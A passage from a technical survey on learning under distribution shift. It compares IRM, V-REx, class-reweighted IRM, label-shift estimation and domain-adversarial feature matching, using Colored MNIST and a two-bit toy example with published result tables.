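| | Positive label, first domain | Positive label, second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.947 | 0.500 |
| Blue | 0.500 | 0.947 |
| Green or blue | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Red | 0.053 | 0.053 |

A representation that records only whether an image is red satisfies exact IRM. Its risks are equal across domains, so its V-REx penalty is also zero. ERM would choose the same representation if it could see only colour, because green and blue have the same label probabilities in the pooled data. The penalty therefore does not change what is learned from colour. This predictor has a risk of 0.263 and beats shape at every penalty weight.

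Balancing therefore fails on CMNIST+ because of how the dataset uses red. In A and B, colour's reliability still differs between the domains after balancing, so the penalties have a difference to detect.

### Adding a penalty within each class

Guo and colleagues proposed keeping the IRMv1 penalty and adding a second one, which pushes the representation towards the same distribution in every domain within each class:

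$$\min\ \sum_e\Big[R_e+\lambda\,\|\nabla_w R_e\|^2\Big]+\beta\sum_y\sum_{e\neq e'}D\big(P_e(\Phi\mid y),\,P_{e'}(\Phi\mid y)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The new term is meant to penalise a representation that encodes the domain, because such a representation has different distributions in the two domains even among examples of one class.

They tried two versions of $D$, both applied to the second-to-last layer. One, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity of representations within each domain with their similarity across domains. The other trains a second network, an adversary, to predict the domain from the representation and the class label, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. This version weights each combination of class and domain by its frequency, so the minority class in each domain has one ninth of the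 majority's weight.

| Method | $\rho=0.8$ (%) | $\rho=0.85$ (%) | $\rho=0.9$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching by MMD, without IRM | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| Matching by adversary, without IRM | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with MMD | 67.1 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| IRM with adversary | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| EIIL | 43.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

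EIIL, an existing method, discards the given domains and infers its own by looking for a split of the data that IRM would penalise heavily. It did better than ERM but worse than IRM using the given domains.

At $\rho=0.8$, the combination with the adversary came within three points of a network given no colour information. Matching alone was no better than ERM, again because of red. At $\rho=0.8$, 10% of positives and 80% of negatives are red in both training domains, so redness satisfies within-class matching perfectly. Redness predicts the class correctly 85% of the time in training, compared with 75% for shape, but only 20% of the time in the test domain. The matching penalty does discourage a network from distinguishing green from blue, which is the part of colour that identifies the domain.

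The success of the combination is harder to explain. Consider a predictor based only on redness, with logits of about 0.99 for images that are not red and −2.59 for red ones. At $\rho=0.8$, its IRMv1 gradient is zero in both unbalanced domains, and its within-class distributions match across them. Its mean risk is 0.43, compared with 0.56 for shape, so the combined objective is lower for redness than for shape at every $\lambda$ and $\beta$. A network that reached the minimum should therefore fail. The 70.2% probably depends on the course of training, such as when the penalty starts and how large it is, both of which Guo and colleagues tuned.

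At $\rho=0.9$ the advantage disappears, and IRM scores about 49% with or without matching. This average does not show what the networks learned, because the test domain is balanced. A network that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and a mixture of runs that used shape and runs that used colour could produce the same figure. The task is difficult because, within each class, redness is as stable across the training domains as shape is, and it predicts the label better. A method therefore cannot learn to prefer shape by comparing these two domains. It would need a further domain in which red is more or less common within a class, or outside knowledge that colour is irrelevant.

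### Shortcuts that the training domains never contradict

IRM failed for a similar reason in an earlier experiment that held the class balance fixed. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) gave each MNIST digit its own two colours in training. They tested on new colours and on the training colours assigned to different digits. To apply IRM, they kept two digits and defined the domains in two ways. The first used four domains, each with one fixed colour per digit. The second used two domains that each contained all four colours, with each digit's colours in the ratio 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM never did better than ERM, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. Replacing IRM's original network with a convolutional one did not help.

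Each colour belongs to only one digit in these data, so the colour determines the label in every domain where it occurs. Exact IRM therefore accepts a colour-based classifier, which makes no training errors, although Galstyan and colleagues thought that IRM should apply, at least in theory. In the two-domain version, overlap was complete because every colour occurred in both domains, but each colour also had the same label in both.

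Their own method uses the colour of each training image as an extra label and penalises dependence between the representation and the colour within each digit. The network could learn the shapes this way, but later in training it began to rely on colour. A model chosen by its accuracy on the training colours scored 100% on those colours, 79.8% on new colours and 34.3% on reassigned colours. Choosing by accuracy on new colours gave about 96% on all three, so finding the right stopping point required data with other colours.

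Domains therefore have to share feature values but differ in how the spurious ones relate to the label. For a model with Gaussian features, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) states the second requirement as a rank condition on the differences between domains, which ensures that every spurious direction changes somewhere in training. Redness in CMNIST+ never changes in this way. Without enough diversity between domains, no amount of data is sufficient to recover the stable features.

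The practical penalty can also fail when domains are very similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* considers a version of IRMv1 that tolerates small gradients. If the domains are nearly alike and a shortcut gives a low training loss, the gradients can be within the tolerance in every domain, so that a model relying on the shortcut counts as invariant.

### Photographs, sketches and unseen values

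Stable features can also lack overlap between domains. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the example of one domain with photographs of birds and another with sketches. Even an ideal representation might place the two in different regions, leaving IRM with nothing to compare. They suggest this as one possible reason why IRM had not outperformed ERM on common image benchmarks, but it remains a conjecture because they did not measure the overlap in those benchmarks.

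Their experiments compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST in which the spurious feature, colour, overlaps almost completely. The share of each colour differs by at most five percentage points between the training domains. With 60,000 examples, IRM had a test error of 32.8% on the original version, compared with 72.0% for ERM. It also did better on two versions where a hidden common cause at least partly links colour to the label noise. With 1,000 examples, IRM had almost no advantage on any of these three versions. On the original, its error was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for ERM. In the fourth version, the labels were clean and colour entered through the selection of examples. Both methods had errors below 10% with 60,000 examples, and neither was clearly better. Good overlap therefore does not guarantee a benefit from IRM, which also needs enough data and a shortcut that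 would otherwise mislead ERM.

Other results concern overlap between the pooled training domains and the test domain. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues study linear classification where the label depends only on the stable features and random noise. Suppose a gap in the space of stable features separates the training examples of the two classes. Many boundaries through the gap fit the data equally well, so if new examples can fall inside it, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error. Even if the stable features overlap with those seen in training, both ERM and IRM can fail when the spurious features take new values.

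The paper's remedy for the second case is an extra penalty on the variance of the model's output, which discourages the output from carrying unnecessary information. On a version of Colored MNIST where shape determines the label, this penalty raised ERM's accuracy from 60.3% to 71.8%. On the original version, ERM with the penalty reached 50.2%, compared with 67.0% for IRM. The penalty does not address a shortcut like redness, whose values all appear in training.

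Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, prove a more optimistic result. If the training domains jointly contain every combination of stable and spurious features, a predictor that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every other domain. CMNIST+ contains every combination of shape and colour, but the theorem does not apply to it because the proof assumes that each label has the same probability given the stable feature in every domain. Under label shift, no single predictor is optimal in both training domains. Vuong and colleagues also note that nobody can verify such conditions with few domains.

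A model that ignores the spurious features on the training data may still use them elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs such a model for data where the spurious features of each domain cluster around a centre. Near the training centres, the model's representation contains only the stable features, but elsewhere it also contains the spurious ones. Very few training examples fall outside the clusters, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in the number of spurious features. In a new domain whose centre is far enough from the training centres, the model gives the same answers as ERM on nearly every example. If the spurious association is reversed in that domain and strong enough, the model is wrong almost every time. More training domains would prevent this only if they roughly covered the space of possible domains, in which case ERM could be expected to do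 just as well.

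## Correcting for class balance, in training and in use

Colour passes both penalties because A and B differ in class balance, and the training labels are enough to correct this. Class reweighting weights each example by its domain and class so that every domain has the same effective class balance. This helps in A and B, although it did not help on CMNIST+, where red was equally reliable in both training domains.

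### Weighting every domain to the same class balance

The method needs a reference class balance $P_0$, usually equal classes. An example with label $y$ in domain $e$ gets the weight $P_0(y)/P_e(y)$. In A, each positive gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each negative a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. In B, positives get 5 and negatives about 0.56. Among A's examples with a positive shape and a positive colour, the 6,075 positives then count as 3,375 and the 25 negatives as 125. Weighting every cell this way turns A and B into the balanced two-bit task.

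Wang and Veitch define generalised IRM (gIRM) as IRM applied to the weighted risks. One classifier has to minimise the weighted risk in every domain. With $r_{1,e}$ and $r_{0,e}$ as the class-conditional risks in domain $e$, the weighted risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{P_0(Y)}{P_e(Y)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right]=P_0(+)\,r_{1,e}+P_0(-)\,r_{0,e}$$

The weighted risk no longer depends on the domain's own class balance. If a representation satisfies conditional invariance, any classifier on top of it has the same two class-conditional risks in every domain. Its weighted risk is therefore also the same in every domain, so the same classifier minimises the weighted risk in all of them. Wang and Veitch prove this for any reference $P_0$. Under label shift, shape therefore satisfies gIRM, although it violates exact IRM.

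Weighting also fixes V-REx, by the same identity. With the weights, any predictor that uses only shape has equal risks in A and B, even if shape is right for 95% of positives and only 75% of negatives.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Wang and Veitch tested IRMv1 and its weighted form, gIRMv1, on two versions of the two-bit task. Both versions have four training domains, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time throughout. In the label-shift version, the class balance is 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% (with the class names swapped, as in A and B). In the covariate-shift version, the same percentages are the shares of positive shapes. The test domain is the same as before, with colour reversed. The table gives the published logits for each combination of shape and colour, and the test accuracies that follow from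 them.

| | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, IRMv1 | 2.53 | −0.93 | −0.08 | −3.19 | 42.5 |
| Label shift, gIRMv1 | 1.16 | 1.08 | −1.11 | −1.03 | 75 |
| Covariate shift, IRMv1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 75 |
| Covariate shift, gIRMv1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Under label shift, IRMv1 predicts "positive" only when both bits are positive. Its accuracy is 42.5%, but if the logit of −0.08 had been slightly above zero, its predictions would have matched colour in all four cases and its accuracy would have been 10%. Its average test loss is 1.32, almost twice the 0.69 from always predicting a probability of 0.5. The weighted version comes close to the ideal shape logits of ±1.10.

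The IRMv1 logits are also close to those calculated earlier for A and B alone. Their gradients in A and B are within 0.0003 of zero, and their mean risk there is 0.358, against a minimum of 0.356. In the other two training domains, however, the gradients would be about 0.04 and −0.11. We would expect this pattern from training on A and B only. A penalty strong enough to bring all four gradients to zero would have left shape as the best choice, because class balance and colour rate vary separately enough across the four domains. The result is good evidence that IRMv1 can fail under label shift, but weaker evidence that it fails with these four domains.

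The number of domains matters in the covariate-shift version too. IRMv1 recovered shape with Wang and Veitch's four domains but failed in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which had the same kind of shift and only two training domains. Requiring a zero gradient in all four domains rules out the colour-only predictor that two domains allow.

### Why balancing destroys the stable relation under covariate shift

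In the covariate-shift version, the weights cause the failure. A domain with 90% positive shapes has 70% positive labels, so each example with a positive label gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 and each with a negative label gets 0.5/0.3. Among 10,000 examples, 6,750 have a positive shape and a positive label, and 2,250 have a positive shape and a negative label. After weighting, these count as about 4,821 and 3,750 examples, so the probability that a positive shape has a positive label falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

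| | 90% positive shapes | 10% positive shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label given a positive shape, before weighting | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same, after weighting | 0.56 | 0.875 |
| Positive label given a negative shape, before weighting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, after weighting | 0.125 | 0.44 |

Weighting has made the previously constant relation between shape and label depend on the domain. It has also weakened that relation, since shape now agrees with the label 61% of the time in both of these domains. In the two milder domains, with 70% and 30% positive shapes, the weighted agreement is 72%. With only the first two domains, a shape predictor with logits of ±0.44 would satisfy IRMv1 because its gradient is zero in both. No single nonzero pair of shape logits $\pm t$ gives zero gradient at both 61% and 72% agreement, and the trained model outputs zero for every input.

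The correct version of IRM therefore depends on what changed between the domains. Wang and Veitch point out that people who use IRM routinely standardise the class balance, often without documenting it. This changes the assumption about the data from covariate shift to label shift, even though it looks like a harmless aid to optimisation. A published result for "IRM" may thus be for gIRM, and two laboratories that report opposite findings on the same dataset may have used data loaders that balance the classes differently. A report on either method should include the effective class balance of the training batches.

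### What large weights cost

Rare classes make the weights large and the estimates noisy. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of about the same precision. When weights bring a domain of $n$ examples to equal classes, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=4\,\pi_e(1-\pi_e)\,n$$

For 10,000 examples, this is 3,600 at a class balance of 90%, about 400 at 99% and about 40 at 99.9%.

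IRMv1 is sensitive to this noise because it squares the gradient, so random errors add to the penalty instead of cancelling. Suppose a domain has 1,000 examples and only 10 are positive. With the weights, sampling noise alone gives the ideal shape predictor an expected squared gradient of about 0.006, although its penalty should be zero. The change in colour's reliability from 90% to 80%, which IRMv1 is supposed to detect, adds only slightly more, about 0.0075 per domain, to the penalty of a colour-only predictor with logits of ±1.73.

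*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* notes that ordinary unweighted training, though biased, may be preferable to a weighted version with high variance. The paper advises anyone who can choose examples by class to collect equal numbers of each. For existing data, a less extreme reference helps. If positives make up 1% of one domain and 3% of another, weighting both to a reference of 2% removes the difference in class balance and keeps the effective sample size at about 99% of the original. This meets the conditions of the theorem on gIRM, but the proof that IRMv1 excludes colour-only predictors no longer applies, because it assumes equal classes.

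Large networks pose another problem. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, point out that weighting has minimal effect when a model can separate the training classes perfectly. A solution with zero training loss still has zero loss after any reweighting. They propose changing the loss instead, by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit during training. For two classes, the model's logit $f(x)$ enters the loss as

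$$f(x)+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The added term accounts for the prior, so $f$ has to learn only what the input contributes. At test time the user drops the term.

Menon and colleagues designed this for a single dataset with many rare classes. With several domains, each domain's loss could include that domain's prior. Shape logits of ±1.10 would then produce the correct probabilities for both shapes in A and in B, so one function of shape would be optimal in both domains without giving any example a weight of 5. The offset alone would not remove the model's reliance on colour, so an invariance penalty would still be necessary, and Menon and colleagues did not test that combination.

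### Using the model where one class dominates

A predictor trained for equal classes gives the wrong probabilities in a domain where the classes are unequal. In a new domain that is 90% positive, the shape predictor with logits ±1.10 is right 75% of the time, as in every other domain, but always answering "positive" would be right 90% of the time.

When the new class balance is known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The probability of each class is multiplied by the ratio of its new share to its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For two classes, this means adding the change in the prior log-odds to the logit. In the example, the model adds $\log 9\approx2.20$:

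| | Positive shape | Negative shape | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for equal classes | 1.10 | −1.10 | 75 | 75 | 0.562 |
| Logits for 90% positives | 3.30 | 1.10 | 90 | 50 | 0.277 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The corrected model always answers "positive", so it is right for every positive and wrong for every negative, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. It still uses shape, assigning a probability of 0.964 to "positive" when the shape is positive and 0.75 when it is negative, and both are correct for this domain. But the evidence from a negative shape is too weak to outweigh the prior whenever positives exceed 75% of the domain. If shape agreed with the label 95% of the time, its logits would be ±2.94, and a negative shape would lead to a negative answer in this domain.

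Neither row of the table is better for every purpose. A screening programme that never returns a negative result is useless, even if it makes the fewest errors. Menon and colleagues minimise balanced error by predicting the class under which the input is most probable, regardless of how common each class is. To get this prediction from a model trained on unequal classes, they subtract the log prior of the training data from its logits, a step known as logit adjustment. They scale the subtracted term by a tuning parameter because neural networks' probabilities are often badly calibrated.

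The correction must start from the prior that the model learned, which is 50% after training with gIRM and equal classes, whatever the raw class counts were. Subtracting A's log-odds of 2.20 from the shape predictor's output would give logits of −1.10 and −3.30, and the model would classify every example as negative. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a milder case of double correction on an image dataset with 100 classes of unequal size. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment lowered overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4% on the rarest classes but fell from 62.4% to 48.7% on the most common ones. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) recommends calculating the effective prior from the model's predictions, since a model with limited capacity may not have learned the class frequencies accurately.

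Small changes in class balance matter little. In a domain with 60% positives, the equal-class shape predictor has a risk of 0.562, compared with 0.547 after correction. Wang and Veitch expect changes of this size to be common, so they expect an invariant representation to predict nearly optimally in many anti-causal tasks.

### Estimating the class balance from unlabelled data

In a new domain, the class balance is often unknown but unlabelled examples are available. Two established methods estimate the class balance from these examples, and both assume label shift.

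The simpler one relies on error rates measured on held-out training data. If the model answers "positive" for a share $t$ of the positives and a share $u$ of the negatives, then in a new domain with class balance $\pi$ it answers "positive" for a share

$$r=\pi\,t+(1-\pi)\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{r-u}{t-u}$$

For the shape predictor, $t=0.75$ and $u=0.25$. If 70% of the answers in the new domain are positive, the estimate is $(0.70-0.25)/0.5=90\%$. With more than two classes, the estimate comes from solving a system of linear equations based on the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against actual classes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* calls this method black-box shift estimation and proves that it converges to the right answer. The model may be biased or badly calibrated as long as the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes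 means $t\neq u$. A weak model gives a noisier estimate because any error in $r$ is divided by $t-u$. Here that doubles the error, so with 1,000 unlabelled examples the estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Epidemiologists have used a version of this estimator since the 1960s.

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an alternative based on expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from the class balance in training and repeats two steps:

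1. Correct the model's probability for each new example, using the current estimate of the class balance.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate.

If 70% of the new examples have a positive shape and the first estimate is 50%, the corrected probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and their average over the new examples is 60%. The next estimates are 67% and 72%, and they converge to 90%. This method doesn't require retraining the model or estimating how the inputs are distributed within each class.

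Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on three medical datasets with classes of equal size, then tested them on data where one class made up 20% of the cases.

| Dataset | Estimate by EM (%) | Estimate by confusion matrix (%) | Accuracy, uncorrected (%) | Accuracy after EM (%) | Accuracy with the true balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
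| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The correction recovered most of the possible gain for diabetes and liver disorders. Correcting a model when the class balance had not changed could slightly reduce accuracy, so the paper recommends first using a likelihood-ratio test to check for a change.

EM assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so it is more sensitive to calibration than the confusion-matrix method. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that EM outperformed black-box shift estimation on several image datasets once they had calibrated the networks with a separate bias term for each class. The usual calibration method, which only rescales the logits, left systematic errors in the average probabilities. They also proved that the likelihood is concave,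 so EM reaches a global maximum, whereas Saerens and colleagues had warned of local maxima. Like *Prior2Posterior*, Alexandari and colleagues take the old prior from the model's average predictions. If it came from label counts that disagreed with those predictions, EM would estimate a shift even on data identical to the training data.

Three recent papers on label shift keep the assumption that inputs have a fixed distribution within each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that a new method consistently beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs, at several levels of calibration and shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) treats a class balance that changes over time. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) covers statistical inference from labelled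 data in the old domain and unlabelled data in the new one. According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), most methods for estimating class proportions have been tested under label shift, and other kinds of shift have received much less attention.

The difference is large under covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) compared several estimators and found that EM and a confusion-matrix method did worse there than simply averaging the model's predicted probabilities. The two-bit task shows why. Suppose someone trains a shape predictor where 90% of shapes are positive and uses it where 10% are. Its probabilities are still correct, and their average is $0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25=30\%$, the true class balance. The confusion-matrix formula uses $t=0.964$ and $u=0.75$ from the training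 domain and gives about −300%, which the method would cut off at zero.

### Estimates from a model that still uses colour

Both label-shift estimators work for a shape predictor even if the correlation between colour and class has reversed. They need only the model's outputs, not the whole input, to have the same distribution within each class across domains. A model that still uses colour does not meet this condition.

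Consider a model that follows colour alone. On the training data from A and B, weighted to equal classes, it answers "positive" for 85% of the positives and 15% of the negatives. In the new domain, 90% of the labels are positive but colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so the model answers "positive" for $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of the examples. The formula then gives

$$\frac{0.18-0.15}{0.85-0.15}\approx4\%$$

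The true figure is 90%, and EM gives the same wrong estimate for this model. After correction, the probability of a positive label is 0.20 for a positive colour and 0.01 for a negative one, so the model predicts "negative" for every example and is right 10% of the time. If the new domain had equal classes, the estimate would be exactly 50%, but only because the errors on the two classes would cancel. A plausible estimate is therefore not evidence that the assumption holds.

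Checking more of the input can reveal the problem. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and Roschewitz and colleagues both suggest matching the class balances first and then looking for remaining differences in the features. In the example, 70% of the new images have a positive shape, which implies 90% positives, while the colours imply 4%, so no class balance fits both. Comparing only the model's answers would miss this conflict, because any share of positive answers between 15% and 85% fits some class balance.

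*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) derives an extra logit adjustment term, with one value per class, for when the distribution within a class changes. One value per class is not enough when the colour is reversed. Among positives, the positive colour becomes less common by a factor of 8.5 and the negative colour more common by a factor of 6, so the correction has to depend on the image as well as the class.

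For models that connect images with text, *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) first corrects the bias in each image's features, then estimates the class balance. This order makes sense when both the features and the class balance have changed, because estimating the balance first would count some of the change in features as a change in class balance. When the correlation between colour and class reverses, the method helps only if the first step removes the model's dependence on colour.

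### Estimating the label and the colour together

Another approach keeps colour and estimates its new relation to the label. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination of label $y$ and spurious factor $z$ as its own class. The images within each combination can stay the same even when the link between $y$ and $z$ changes. For example, red 7s can become more or less common without looking any different. Existing label-shift methods therefore apply to the combined classes.

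In the test domain of the two-bit task, half the examples are positive and colour matches the label 10% of the time. Among unlabelled examples with a positive colour, 30% have a positive shape, so the earlier formula gives $(0.30-0.25)/0.5=10\%$ positives. Among those with a negative colour, 70% have a positive shape, which gives 90% positives. The unlabelled data therefore show that the relationship between colour and label is reversed. A model that predicts the opposite of colour is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best model that ignores colour.

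Sun and colleagues train a network to predict label and factor together, using logit adjustment so that all combinations count equally. After calibration, they run EM on unlabelled data from the new domain. In their version of Colored MNIST, they trained with a strong link between colour and label and tested on 21 distributions, ranging from one extreme of that link to the other. The ordinarily trained model did steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. Models that ignored colour performed about equally well everywhere. The adapted model matched them where colour and label were unrelated and did better wherever the two were linked, in either direction. This held for batches of 64 and 512 unlabelled images, and larger batches brought the model closer to the result with the true proportions of each combination. They found the same pattern on chest X-rays, where they predicted fluid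 around the lungs with the patient's sex as the spurious factor.

The results on four standard benchmarks were less uniform. On Waterbirds, which shows birds on land or water backgrounds, the adapted model had an average accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training. On online comments labelled by annotators as toxic or not, its accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The most common combination in the training comments was even more common in the test data, which favoured a model trained mainly on that combination.

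Unlike IRM and V-REx, this approach needs labels for the spurious factor in the training data and unlabelled data from the new domain. Sun and colleagues got good results on the benchmarks with up to 90% of the factor labels missing, but the factor still has to be known in advance. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* does not require the factor to be known, because it assumes that each class consists of several unknown subclasses whose frequencies may change. If those subclasses were the two colours, the correction would be the same. Both methods fail if the images within a combination also change, for instance because a new scanner makes every image darker.

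## Matching features within each class

Class reweighting equalises the class balance before an invariance penalty compares the domains. A method can instead leave the balance unchanged and enforce conditional invariance directly by comparing the domains one class at a time.

### Three kinds of invariance

Researchers use the phrase "invariant representation" for at least three requirements on a representation $\Phi$:

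- **Overall matching:** $P_e(\Phi)$ is the same in every domain.
- **Conditional invariance:** $P_e(\Phi\mid Y)$ is the same in every domain.
- **Exact IRM:** $P_e(Y\mid\Phi)$ is the same in every domain.

In Wang and Veitch's terms, overall matching suits the confounded-outcome family, conditional invariance suits the anti-causal family, and exact IRM suits the confounded-descendant family. The table gives the probabilities for the two-bit example when the class balances differ. Each cell shows the value for domain A, then the value for domain B.

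| | Shape, label shift | Colour, label shift | Shape, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all examples with the positive value | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Share among positives | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.964 / 0.25 |
| Share among negatives | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.036 |
| Probability of a positive label, given the positive value | 0.964 / 0.25 | 0.988 / 0.308 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

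Under label shift, shape satisfies only conditional invariance. Colour violates all three requirements, but its within-class shares differ by just ten percentage points.

Overall matching and conditional invariance conflict whenever the class balances differ. If $\Phi$ satisfies conditional invariance, then

$$P_A(\Phi)-P_B(\Phi)=(\pi_A-\pi_B)\,\big[P(\Phi\mid +)-P(\Phi\mid -)\big]$$

The left side is zero only if $\Phi$ has the same distribution in both classes, and then $\Phi$ carries no information about the label. A network that matches overall distributions can therefore separate the classes only with features whose within-class distribution changes between domains, which are the features it should avoid.

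Of the representations that sort the four combinations of shape and colour into two groups, the one that records only whether the two bits agree gives the closest overall match between domains A and B. The bits agree in 70% of examples in A and 65% in B. But whether or not they agree, the label is positive 90% of the time in A and 10% in B, so this representation doesn't help predict the label within either domain.

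### The price of matching overall distributions

Domain-adversarial training is a common way to match overall distributions. Like Guo and colleagues' method, it uses an adversary, but this adversary receives only the representation, not the class label. Domain-adversarial training comes from domain adaptation, where the source domain has labels and the target domain does not.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this method must cost accuracy if the class balances differ enough. Their bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The proof goes from the true labels in one domain to the predicted labels there, then to the predicted labels in the other domain, and finally to the true labels there. The total length of these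 three steps is at least the distance between the two true label distributions. The middle step can be no longer than the distance between the feature distributions, because the predictions depend only on the features. A low error rate keeps each of the other two steps short. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, the error rates $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ satisfy

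$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(P_A(Y),P_B(Y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(P_A(\Phi),P_B(\Phi)\big)\Big)^2$$

For class balances of 90% and 10%, the distance between the label distributions is 0.73. If the features match perfectly, the two error rates must therefore sum to at least 0.27.

For two classes, counting errors gives a stronger result. A classifier on perfectly matched features predicts "positive" for the same share $r$ of examples in both domains. It makes errors on at least $|0.9-r|$ of the examples in A and $|r-0.1|$ of those in B, so the error rates sum to at least 0.8. Average accuracy is therefore at most 60%, even if the images fully determine the labels. The shape rule is 75% accurate despite the label noise.

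Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always tight, and that overall matching can fail even when class balances are equal. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The positives are the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two distributions identical, but it gives the positives in each domain the same values as the negatives in the other. Any classifier trained on the shifted inputs then has source and target error rates that sum to 1, although a simple rule on the original inputs classifies both domains perfectly.

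Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the experiment did not vary the class balance, so a mismatch within classes could also have caused it.

### Generalised label shift: adding class weights

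A year later, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to noisy labels and more than two classes, and proposed a different target for the matching. Its assumption, generalised label shift, is that conditional invariance between the source and the target holds for some representation, not necessarily for the whole input. In A and B, shape meets this requirement but the full pair of bits does not.

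They proved that, under generalised label shift, the error rates in the two domains sum to at most twice the highest per-class error rate in the source domain. For the shape rule, this bound is $2\times0.25=0.5$, which equals the sum of its error rates in A and B.

The target has no labels, so the method cannot compare the classes directly. It weights each source example by its class's share of the target divided by the class's share of the source, then matches the weighted source to the target. With A as the source and B as the target, positives get a weight of 1/9 and negatives a weight of 9. The weighted share of positive shapes in A is then $0.675/9+0.025\times9=0.30$, the same as in B. The training procedure estimates the weights from the confusion matrix, as black-box shift estimation does, and updates them after every pass through the data.

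To test the method, Tachet des Combes and colleagues made the class balances unequal by keeping only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for handwritten digits, VisDA (transfer from synthetic to real images) and Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects).

| | Digits | VisDA | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
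| Domain-adversarial training | 83.2 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| The same with estimated class weights | 92.5 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| The same with the true class weights | 94.5 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

On the digits, weighting only the matching term raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%, so most of the gain came from correcting the match and little from balanced training. In 100 more digit tasks with random subsets of the classes, the weighted method did better every time, and its advantage grew with the difference in class balance. All these figures use the best test accuracy reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

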